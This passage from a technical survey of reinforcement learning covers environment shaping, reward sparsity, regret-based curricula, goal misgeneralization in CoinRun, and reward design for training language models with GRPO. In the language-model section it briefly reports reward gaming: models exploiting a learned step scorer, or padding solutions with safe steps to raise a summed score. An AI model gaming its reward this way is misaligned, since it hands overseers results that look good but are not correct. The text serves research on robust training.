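| Scavenging: find food and avoid predators | Food appears nearby at first | Predators more often move at random instead of chasing |
| Salad: combine lettuce and carrots | Ingredients appear nearby at first | Ingredients grow in random places more often |
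| Factory: get wood and metal from workers and make an axe | Workers come toward the agent | Workers move at random more often |
| Food collector: eat green spheres and avoid red ones | Distance at which spheres appear | Spheres move faster |

The first four tasks take place on an 8×8 grid, and the agent sees only the 5×5 squares around it. The fifth is an existing task with continuous movement. Every agent used the same network and the same variant of DQN. Co-Reyes and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds in each condition and tested them in 100 generated environments. The tests used the original version of each task, without shaping or added dynamism, so an easier training environment would not by itself have raised the scores.

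The percentages they give for dynamism, apparently all from the salad task, are striking:

| Training world | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0% | 12% |
| Dynamic | 70% | 95% |

A dynamic world helped more than resets did, and the two together worked best. But in hunting, agents in a dynamic world without resets did almost as well as agents with resets.

Environment shaping also beat reward shaping in the original tasks, most clearly in hunting and the factory. Co-Reyes and colleagues tried one reward that penalized distance to the next object and another that gave a one-time bonus for picking an object up. In hunting, an agent trained with the distance reward walked to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. One trained with the pickup reward took the axe and then stood still. In the examples shown, agents trained in shaped environments completed the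 task within 15 steps. However, the distance reward isn't potential-based, so they didn't compare environment shaping with the safest kind of reward shaping.

### Why livelier worlds helped in static tests

An agent has very little to learn from in a static world without resets. The agents in the salad task often got stuck in a corner or an area without ingredients, where they kept seeing the same few squares and never earned a reward. If ingredients keep appearing in new places, some will eventually appear next to a stuck agent.

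Measurements in the factory task support this. A policy choosing actions at random took an average of 908 steps to reach its first reward in the static world, 657 in the dynamic one and 407 in the shaped one. The figures varied a lot between runs. The variety of states that a random policy met also rose with dynamism:

| Chance that a worker moves at random | Entropy of visited states |
|---|---|
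| 0 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 |

Entropy is on a logarithmic scale. The rise from 6.2 to 8.4 is roughly equivalent to meeting nine times as many equally common states.

This probably also explains why the agents did better in static worlds. The 100 test worlds were each static but differed from one another. An agent trained in a single static world sees only one arrangement of objects, while an agent trained in a dynamic world sees many. Dynamism therefore differs from sticky actions, which affect only the agent's own movements.

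Co-Reyes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why added randomness helps. Learning is slow when a good policy would spend time in states that the untrained policy almost never visits. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the added randomness spreads out, it brings the distribution of visited states closer to uniform. This helps guard against the agent never seeing the states it needs, much as a mild reset would.

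Environment shaping addresses the problem more directly. Suppose a hunt consists of three subtasks that each take five correct moves, with four choices per move. Completing the whole hunt by chance then takes about 4^15 (a billion) attempts. If the environment starts with food nearby, and later has prey and an axe nearby, the agent can learn the last subtask first and needs luck for only one subtask at a time. Learning the hunt this way takes roughly 3 × 4^5 (about 3,000) attempts.

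Too much dynamism can hurt performance. Agents trained with a random-event probability of 0.5 did worse than those trained with 0.1, even though the variety of states was slightly higher at 0.5. Co-Reyes and colleagues think that planning a long sequence becomes too hard when the environment keeps changing. They also compared dynamism with an exploration bonus in the factory task, and the agent with the bonus still struggled.

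The evidence comes mostly from very small grids and one learning algorithm, and people designed both the helpful and the random changes. In scavenging, dynamism also made the task easier, because a predator that wanders at random is less dangerous than one that chases the agent. The tests covered only the same five tasks, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would handle a new rule or a new kind of object.

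### Sparse first, dense later

If early exploration matters so much, a designer could also keep the environment unchanged and delay the dense reward. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Sparse to Dense*, inspired by toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. Their agents first received a reward only for reaching the goal. Later in training, the researchers added a potential-based reward for getting closer to it.

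They tried switching after about one, two or three twelfths of training. For comparison, they trained agents with only the sparse reward, only the dense reward, or the dense reward first. These are average scores from at least six runs, on a different scale for each task:

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Switch at 1/12 | Switch at 2/12 | Switch at 3/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 | 63.4 | 168.9 |
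| Moving a cart with a pole to a goal | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 94.2 |
| Finding a goal in a cluttered 3D room | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 25.8 |

The best switching time beat both constant rewards in every task, but it varied by task, and a bad choice could hurt performance. Taking the best of three schedules also gives the method an advantage over the constant rewards, which had only one version each. Switching from the dense reward to the sparse one was also tried with three schedules, but it never did as well as the best sparse-to-dense schedule.

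In the robot arm task, agents with only the sparse reward scored zero, so the sparse phase is unlikely to have helped by teaching agents to reach the goal. Park and colleagues attribute the benefit to free exploration, which seems plausible. SAC, the algorithm they used for this task, also favors varied actions, and this preference probably has more influence when the task gives almost no reward. In the 3D room, agents that began with the sparse reward took more varied routes than those with only the dense reward, which headed more directly for the goal.

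The evidence on stability is mixed. In the 3D room, success rates varied much less between runs after the switch than with the dense reward alone. In the landing task, however, the runs that switched at 2/12 had a standard deviation of 161 points, compared with 15 for the dense reward.

To study generalization, Park and colleagues measured sharpness, which is how much a policy's training loss can rise when its parameters change slightly. Networks with low sharpness often do better on new data. In the landing task, the best schedule had a sharpness of 7.5, against 8.7 for the dense reward, but switching at 2/12 gave 1,232. Low sharpness is weak evidence that a policy will generalize, however, because the agents that never succeeded in the robot arm task had the lowest sharpness of all, 0.09. Park and colleagues explain that these agents' networks had probably received hardly any useful updates.

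Park and colleagues' direct tests are more convincing. Agents trained with the sparse-to-dense schedule did best in a first-person maze with three wall textures they had never seen, and in another maze where the goal appeared in a new place, though both changes are fairly mild. Park and colleagues also set the switching time by hand and leave an automatic method to future work.

### Why a small target is worse than a late reward

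These experiments suggest that exploration and varied states help with sparse rewards, but the experiments involve too many interacting factors to determine exactly why. In a November 2026 paper, Vastola and Rajan solved a model simple enough to analyze mathematically.

An agent pursues a target. At the start of an episode, it may observe some features, such as the target's velocity. It then commits to a series of movements, which add up to a final position. The return has two parts:

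return = −(cost of effort) + g·C·exp(−κ·distance²/2)

Here g sets the size of the reward, C is a constant that depends on κ, and the distance is measured from the agent's final position to the target. A larger κ makes the reward spatially sparser, because it is high only within about 1/√κ of the target. The reward for reaching the target comes at the end, so adding movements makes it temporally sparser.

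In the simplest version, the target is in the same place every time. The agent learns by REINFORCE and adds random noise to its movements to explore. Let d be the distance between its average final position and the target, measured in effective target widths. An effective width combines the size of the target with the spread of the agent's exploration. If effort costs almost nothing, the squared distance changes during training as

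rate of change of d² ∝ −d²·exp(−d²/2)

The exponential factor reflects how often the agent hits the target. Close to the target, it is near 1, and the error shrinks by a roughly constant fraction per unit of training. The factor falls to 0.0003 at a distance of 4 widths and to 0.000000015 at 6 widths. At these distances, the agent almost never gets a useful reward, so its policy barely changes.

For a distant start, the training time is approximately

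t ∝ exp(d²/2)/d²

Starting 4 widths away gives e^8/16, or about 186, while starting 6 widths away gives e^18/36, or about 1.82 million. An agent that starts 1.5 times as far away therefore needs about 9,800 times as much training by this approximation, or about 8,800 times by the exact solution. Extra spatial dimensions have a similar effect, because the squared distances in each direction add up.

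Adding more movements doesn't cause this slowdown. The reward for hitting the target depends only on where the movements end up once they are added together, so the agent can learn to finish near the target before it has worked out the individual movements. In the refinement phase that follows, it straightens its path to save effort.

This phase can be long, but it isn't exponentially slow. Suppose the effort cost corrects errors at a rate of 0.1, and the target reward adds 0.9 for errors in the final position, so those errors shrink at a rate of 1.0. Differences between the individual movements shrink at only 0.1, because the target reward doesn't depend on them. Refinement therefore takes ten times as long as learning the final position from nearby, however many movements there are.

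### How varied states widen the target

The agent can escape the exponential slowdown by exploring more widely when it is far from the target. Vastola and Rajan calculate that the best amount of noise at each point in training is about as large as the remaining error. With this schedule, training time grows with the cube of the starting distance, now measured in widths of the target. Starting 6 widths away instead of 4 then takes about 3.4 times as long, rather than thousands of times as long.

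Highly variable states can produce a similar effect without anyone adjusting the noise. Suppose the target's final position depends on features that change from episode to episode, and the agent responds to them wrongly at first, so its misses vary. Even if it is 6 widths off on average, in some episodes the error in its response cancels the average error, and it hits the target. In the equations, the spread of its misses adds to the effective size of the target.

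Learning can increase the spread at first. Errors that vary more produce more hits, so the agent's response to the features moves further from the correct one. Once the spread roughly matches the average error, the agent gets enough reward to correct its average position, and the spread shrinks again. Training time then grows polynomially with the starting distance instead of exponentially. This result holds in the limit where the features vary so strongly that the agent's response to them adapts much faster than its average position.

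In this model, an agent has more to learn when states vary, but it can learn faster. The same pattern appeared in Procgen, where adding levels often raised training scores, and in the robot arm experiments with moving targets. The model doesn't prove that those results had the same cause, and it doesn't reproduce the harm that too much dynamism caused in the grid worlds.

The analysis is considerably simplified. The policy is a linear function of the features, each movement has its own separate parameters, and the equations leave out the randomness of real training. The agent also fixes all its movements in advance, so it can't react to what happens along the way. In most tasks, an early action changes what the agent sees and can do later, and Vastola and Rajan expect learning to be more complicated in such tasks.

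In such tasks, late rewards can impair learning more than the model suggests. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained a team of agents to cross two laser beams in a small grid world and reach an exit. In one version, they added a potential-based reward for each crossing and delayed it by zero to four steps. Reward density was the same for every delay, but the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner after the crossing.

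## 2020 to 2025: choosing which variation to train on

Varied levels help an agent only if it can learn something from them. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) notes that many randomly generated levels add little to learning. Many are too easy to teach the agent anything, and others are impossible to solve. Automatic domain randomization had already adjusted the range of each simulator setting according to the agent's success. From 2020, several research groups built algorithms that assess whole levels and choose those that suit the agent's current ability.

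### Difficult but solvable levels

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with mazes. A program that scatters blocks at random rarely builds a corridor, and one designed to make the agent fail can wall off the goal, so neither teaches an agent to find its way through a maze.

Their solution uses regret, which measures how much better the agent could have done:

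regret = best achievable return in a level − the agent's return in that level

Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goal behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A program that minimizes the agent's return would choose the solid wall, while one that maximizes regret would choose the corridor, the only one of the three levels where the agent has something to learn.

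If a program always picks the level with the highest regret, the agent's best response is to make its largest regret as small as possible. Decision theorists call this minimax regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that if every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds in every solvable level, then any minimax regret policy does too. Failing in even one solvable level would leave it with a large regret. Maximizing the average return doesn't guarantee success in every solvable level, since an agent can fail in a few rare ones and still have a high average.

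Designers usually don't know the best achievable return. Later methods differ mainly in how they estimate it and where they get their levels.

### Comparing the agent with a second agent

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels. The adversary builds the levels, placing the starting point, the goal and then the blocks one at a time.

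Both agents play each level several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents' returns are zero and so is the adversary's reward, so training favors solvable levels.

The adversary also has an incentive to start with easy levels. If quicker solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest in simple levels, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

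Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per method. PAIRED agents solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and the one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimized their return solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze. Agents trained on random levels never solved either.

The estimate can also be wrong, because it compares the agent with another learner rather than with the best possible policy. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, tried PAIRED on a car-racing game. The adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks became simpler over time. The protagonist drove badly even on simple tracks, and did worse than agents trained on random tracks.

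### Replaying levels the agent can't yet predict

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) takes a simpler approach. It keeps the random generator but replays the levels that seem most useful. It needs no second agent and no control over how the generator works.

It uses the value network that PPO already trains alongside the policy. This network predicts the return V(s) that the agent will earn from a state s onward. After each step, the prediction error is

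δ = r + γ·V(s') − V(s)

The method adds to each error the discounted errors that follow it, then scores the level by the average size of these sums over the agent's latest episode there. Suppose a maze gives a single reward of 1 at the goal, with no discounting. An agent that always fails learns to predict 0 and receives 0, so its error is near zero. The same is true of an agent that always succeeds, which predicts 1 and receives 1. But an agent that succeeds half the time predicts about 0.5, so it is off by about 0.5 whether it succeeds or fails. High-scoring levels therefore tend to be ones the agent can solve only sometimes.

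At the start of each episode, the method either draws a new level or replays an old one. It chooses old levels with probability

P = (1 − ρ)·P_score + ρ·P_staleness

P_score favors levels with high scores. P_staleness favors levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores came from an older version of the policy. In the main experiments on Procgen, ρ was 0.1, and P_score weighted levels by rank so steeply that the top level received 99.9% of its probability. Jiang and colleagues found that the method helped only when it used both P_score and P_staleness.

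"Prioritized Level Replay" trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. On new levels, prioritized replay raised the average return by 28% compared with choosing training levels uniformly, and by 76% when combined with a method that alters the agent's images during training. With replay alone, the average score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish and from 4.2 to 6.8 in Leaper, but stayed at 5.5 in Maze.

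In a separate set of mazes with locked doors and sparse rewards, agents trained on 6,000 levels with prioritized replay did better on new levels than agents trained on levels drawn uniformly from about 4 billion. At least in these mazes, choosing levels well mattered more than having a practically unlimited supply. Prioritized replay gradually shifted training toward harder levels, although it was given no information about their difficulty.

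Prediction error isn't the same as regret, however. A level with a random outcome can keep producing errors even when the agent has nothing left to learn. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced the score with one of two estimates of regret:

- The average of the positive errors only, which is high when the agent does better than its value network predicted.
- The highest return the agent has ever earned in that level, minus the return it currently expects.

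They also stopped the agent from learning on newly generated levels. The agent still plays each new level once so the method can score it, but updates its policy only on replayed levels. Training on the new random levels would pull the policy toward whatever works in typical random levels and worsen its worst-case performance.

In car racing, this version, robust prioritized level replay, learned from only half of the agent's experience but outperformed the original method on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits. In the mazes, both versions of level replay needed well under 250 million training steps to outperform PAIRED, even when PAIRED had trained for 3 billion.

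The maze test gives a sparse reward at the goal, while the car racing test gives dense rewards. Training on random tracks produced moderately successful drivers, and Jiang and colleagues think this is partly because dense rewards made the task easier to learn. Choosing tracks by regret still led to clearly better driving, so this method helped with both kinds of reward.

### ACCEL: building on useful levels

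Replay can only choose from what the generator happens to produce. As the agent improves, a random generator becomes less and less likely to produce a level that still challenges it. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with ACCEL, which makes small changes to levels that have already proved useful. In the mazes, it works like this:

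1. Fill a store of levels with simple examples, such as empty rooms.
2. Before each round, decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
3. If the choice is a new level, let the agent play it without learning. Estimate the agent's regret from its positive prediction errors, and store the level if the estimate is high enough.
4. If the choice is a stored level, pick one with high estimated regret, let the agent play it and update the policy.
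5. Make a few random edits to the level the agent has just replayed, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal.
6. Let the agent play the edited version without learning, and store it if the estimated regret is high enough.

The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If the agent can almost solve a maze, adding one block may produce another it can almost solve. A small edit can also change the solution completely, for example by blocking the left-hand path, so the agent can't rely on a memorized route.

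Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents on mazes of 51×51 squares, about ten times larger than the training mazes. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them, agents trained with robust level replay solved 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a general strategy for mazes of this kind.

The researchers also trained a two-legged walker, which receives dense rewards. These are the percentages of test courses completed after training on ground with stumps, pits and rough patches:

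| Test course | Robust level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4 | 44 |
| Pits | 20 | 61 |
| Rough ground | 23 | 73 |
| Mixed obstacles | 21 | 65 |
| Stairs, absent from training | 2 | 12 |
| Extremely difficult mixtures | 1 | 12 |

Agents trained with ACCEL did far better on almost every course, but they rarely managed the stairs, which ACCEL could not build as training levels. In a related experiment with more adjustable terrain settings, all the other methods struggled. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that when most courses are too hard, walkers learn to avoid the penalty for falling instead of moving forward. If so, badly chosen levels can lead an agent to stand still even when the reward is dense.

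ACCEL's success came from starting with simple levels as well as from editing. For the walker, starting with simple levels mattered more than editing when the parts were tested separately. In some environments, it may be hard to say which levels are simple.

DeepMind tried adaptive task selection on a much larger scale. In its 2021 XLand project, agents played about 700,000 generated games in 4,000 three-dimensional worlds, and the training process kept adjusting which tasks they received. Its 2023 successor, AdA, trained on tasks selected to be near the limit of the agent's ability. AdA performed better when the training tasks were more numerous and diverse, but larger networks and longer memory also improved its performance.

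### Limits of regret-based training

The theoretical guarantees apply only at equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the program choosing the levels could do better by changing its strategy alone. Jiang and colleagues note that training isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium. The designer still has to decide what can vary, and the guarantees don't cover differences between training and test in anything the level generator can't change.

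Training can also stall at the equilibrium itself. Suppose a level has two identical doors, with the goal behind one of them, and the agent can't tell which. A policy given the answer would always succeed, so the agent's regret stays high however much it practices. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that a program that chooses levels to maximize regret may keep choosing ones like this, even though the agent could still improve in others. Its algorithm, ReMiDi, continues training on the remaining levels.

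### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent trained with too little variation can lose its skill in new levels, but it can also keep its skill and use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second failure, mostly in modified Procgen games.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on standard CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

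The training levels varied in many ways, but not in the one that would have separated the goal of getting the coin from the goal of running to the right. Pursuing either goal earned the same reward in every level. The reward was correctly specified, because only the coin gave one. The training set was also large enough, since the study's standard setup used 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network in the original CoinRun study had needed to close its generalization gap.

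The researchers then randomized the coin's position in 0% to 20% of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels made agents miss the coin much less often, and helped more than the variety in all the other levels. Randomizing a larger share helped further.

The agent's value network gave higher values to positions near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, even though its value network predicted the most reward just in front of the wall. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

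Similar failures appeared in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small area around the corner didn't solve the problem. Agents kept using the location until the area was quite large.
- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether color or shape mattered.
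- In a game that rewarded only opening chests, each chest used up one key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Reward density may partly explain this problem in the game with the keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to pursue keys partly because they encountered keys more often than they earned the actual reward. An agent may therefore come to value an intermediate step even when the designer gives no extra reward for it.

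### Using regret to find the rare levels

Ordinary training may not correct the wrong goal if the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end earns 1 point in the other 99% and, at worst, nothing in these. Its average return is at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, so learning to pursue the coin would add at most 0.01. A program that maximizes regret would instead give this agent only the levels where it fails, where its regret is 1.

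*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into two theorems. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal does badly at the right one. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, with returns scaled from 0 to 1.

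- If α is no larger than ε, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can still meet this standard.
- If a policy's largest regret is instead within ε of the minimum possible, its return will be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels, including a mixture made up entirely of distinguishing ones.

The first theorem shows only that the failure is possible. The second assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, though a weaker version covers agents with a partial view. The second theorem also requires that the training program can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The last condition matters because designers may overlook reward mistakes that affect only unusual situations.

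Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds, two with a mouse looking for cheese and one with keys and chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and compared random sampling with robust level replay and ACCEL. With random sampling, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

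The regret-based methods usually found the rare levels and replayed them more often. In the world where the cheese is normally in the corner, they all learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the true best return for each level, which they calculated with a route-finding algorithm. With those returns, it learned the right goal in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

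Designers rarely have that information. The more realistic version estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent had earned there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the world with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high return in them by chance. The method probably underestimated how much the agent could improve in these levels and selected them too rarely, although the agent needed them most. When rewards are too sparse, the program that chooses the levels may therefore lack useful information, just as the agent does.

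Level replay can't help when there are no distinguishing levels to find. ACCEL could still succeed, but only when its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner.

### What an agent must know to handle every change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent must learn how the parts of its environment affect one another to cope with a wide range of changes.

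Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a causal model, which consists of a set of variables, arrows showing which ones directly affect which, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. A local intervention changes one variable without depending on the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent knows which change has occurred and must choose well without further training. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment, and who must adjust without experimenting on them.

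Their main theorem concerns an agent that makes the best choice under every local intervention and every random mixture of such interventions. For almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward.

A simple example shows how the reconstruction works. An agent decides each morning whether to wear boots, and earns 1 point if the boots match the state of the street (boots if it's wet, shoes if it's dry). The street is normally wet on an unknown share p of days. An observer tells the agent that a cleaning truck will soak the street on a randomly chosen share q of days. The street is then wet with probability

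q + (1 − q)·p

The best choice switches from shoes to boots when this probability passes 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The observer has learned how often the street is wet from the agent's choices alone. The observer can repeat the test while changing other variables, such as rainfall, to find out which of them affect the street and how strongly.

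A second theorem covers nearly optimal agents. If their regret is small, the reconstructed model is approximately right, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, though it may leave out weak causal links. A third theorem states the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can use it to find good policies under these changes.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent must handle local interventions on every variable in the environment. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the model.
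- The best choice must depend on how the environment behaves. If boots were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. This excludes the mazes, games and robots discussed so far, where each action changes the next state. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to such tasks but don't prove it.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that the type of task matters, because an agent that maximizes only its next reward can be optimal without learning how likely its actions are to lead to each new state.

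The theorem also doesn't show that training in varied environments will produce a causal model, only that an agent must have learned one if it is already robust. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that can't be inferred from its training data. The standard CoinRun levels appear to be an example, since the coin is always at the end of the level and an agent can't tell from the data which one brings the reward. The theorem doesn't specify how many environments are enough. It shows that the agent's behavior contains the same information as a causal model, but not that a network stores the model in a recognizable form.

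### When training without noise works better

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found many cases where training agents under the test conditions was not the safest choice, even though it exposed them to the changes they would face. They compare training without those changes to learning tennis indoors, where a beginner can practice the basic strokes without wind.

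They wrote simplified versions of three Atari games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and created 60 variations in total by changing the layouts and the way the games respond. They made two kinds of change to the games' behavior:

- In noise injection, they added random numbers to the table of probabilities that determines the next state, then rescaled the table so that the probabilities summed to 1. The game could then occasionally jump to a state that would normally be impossible. They drew new noise before each game.
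- In what they call semantic variations, they changed the behavior of a character. Ghosts in Pac-Man could teleport or chase the player, for example, and the computer's paddle in Pong could follow the ball instead of moving at random.

Each test compared agents trained in the altered game with agents trained in a different version, such as the one without noise. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents. In the noisy game, agents trained without noise scored higher than agents trained with it in several Pac-Man layouts, and did as well or better in Pong and Breakout. Agents trained against ordinary ghosts also did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones.

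Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the agents explored. They listed every combination of state and action, and measured what share of them only one of the two agents had tried. When this share was small, the agent trained without noise tended to do as well as the other or better. When it was large, the agent trained in the noisy game usually won, presumably because the other had never met some of the situations it needed to handle. The relationship was modest, with correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. (The paper gives both as positive numbers, but its own definitions and its comparison of the two groups imply negative ones.)

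Another likely reason is that the injected noise rarely changes which action is best. If Pac-Man should go left whether or not a ghost might jump at random, training with the jumps only makes it harder to estimate the value of going left. The robot hand's best movements, by contrast, depended on friction and weight.

The main experiments also used Q-learning and a similar algorithm, SARSA. Both store their values in a table, so what the agent learns in one state doesn't carry over to similar ones. This makes noise that spreads experience over more states especially harmful to learning. Bono and colleagues report some tests with DQN, but they leave open whether the effect holds for deep reinforcement learning in general.

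## 2022 to 2026: how often to reward a language model

The choice between frequent and rare rewards returned when developers began training language models with reinforcement learning. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and a complete response is an episode. OpenAI first trained language models this way at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, which received one score for each complete response. A model that works as an agent also calls tools and reads the results over many turns, so a single reward at the end may have to cover dozens of decisions.

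### From graded steps to graded answers

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether an answer matches the known solution. A process reward scores the intermediate steps.

In 2023, process rewards looked like the better choice for mathematics. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 individual steps in written solutions, then trained a model to score steps the same way. When this model picked the best of many solutions to a problem, its choice was correct about 78% of the time, against 72% for a model trained to judge whole solutions. But the researchers used these scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model trained on such scores can learn to write steps that score well whether or not they are correct.

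The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem with DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its developers tried process rewards but gave them up because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and because the model could exploit a learned scorer, which also needed retraining. They relied mainly on a program that checked the final answer. The resulting model was so good at mathematics that many other developers adopted outcome rewards too.

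Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that outcome rewards can reinforce a right answer reached for the wrong reasons. Part of the trouble with process rewards may come from adding them up. Yang and colleagues describe work by Cheng and others, who greatly reduced the exploitation of step scores by valuing a solution at the lowest of its remaining scores instead of their sum. A model can raise the sum, but not the minimum, by padding its solution with safe steps.

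### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. Instead of training a value network as PPO does, GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i, with reward R_i, receives the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage takes the place of the return in the REINFORCE formula and applies equally to every token of the attempt.

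Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate. A model that succeeds half the time fails all eight attempts in only 0.4% of groups. At a 5% success rate, this rises to 66%, and at 1%, to 92%. Some training programs therefore discard groups with identical results and draw new tasks in their place, which saves computation on the update but teaches the model nothing about the tasks it can't solve. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in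 which the right output has a probability so close to zero that the model may never produce it in training. The paper proposes partial credit, such as a reward that rises as the output needs fewer edits to match the target.

### Partial credit at the end

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested partial credit on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools that read or change a database, and a program checks the database at the end. The researchers collected one batch of attempts per run from a model with 14 billion parameters, then updated copies of the model on the same batch with different rewards. This table gives the average score on new tasks, which measures how well the final database passed the checks:

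| Reward used for the update | Test score |
|---|---|
| No update | 0.522 |
| Success or failure | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, spread over all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial credit in three levels (0, 0.5 or 1), spread over all turns | 0.560 |
| Partial credit, concentrated on turns that changed the score | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, concentrated on random turns | 0.513 |

Partial credit worked better than the success-or-failure reward, and a three-level version did almost as well as the fine-grained one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that partial credit helped because it provided some usable comparison between attempts in groups where every attempt failed.

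Concentrating the credit on particular turns removed the benefit, and it made little difference whether those turns were the ones that had made progress. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came in a single turn, when the agent wrote its changes to the database. But a successful attempt takes five to eight tool calls, most of which only look things up. An agent can't exchange an order it has never looked up, but the lookup changes nothing in the database and so earns no credit for progress, whereas spreading the credit evenly rewards every call.

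The successful version was still temporally sparse, because the model received a single score for the whole attempt. It reduced only spatial sparsity, which is the more harmful kind in Vastola and Rajan's model. The experiment is narrow, with one update per run and only five runs (four for the random turns). The advantage of partial credit over the success-or-failure reward has a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.149. Zhou and colleagues stopped after one update because each copy would then have collected different data.

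### Rewards for each turn on Tau-Bench

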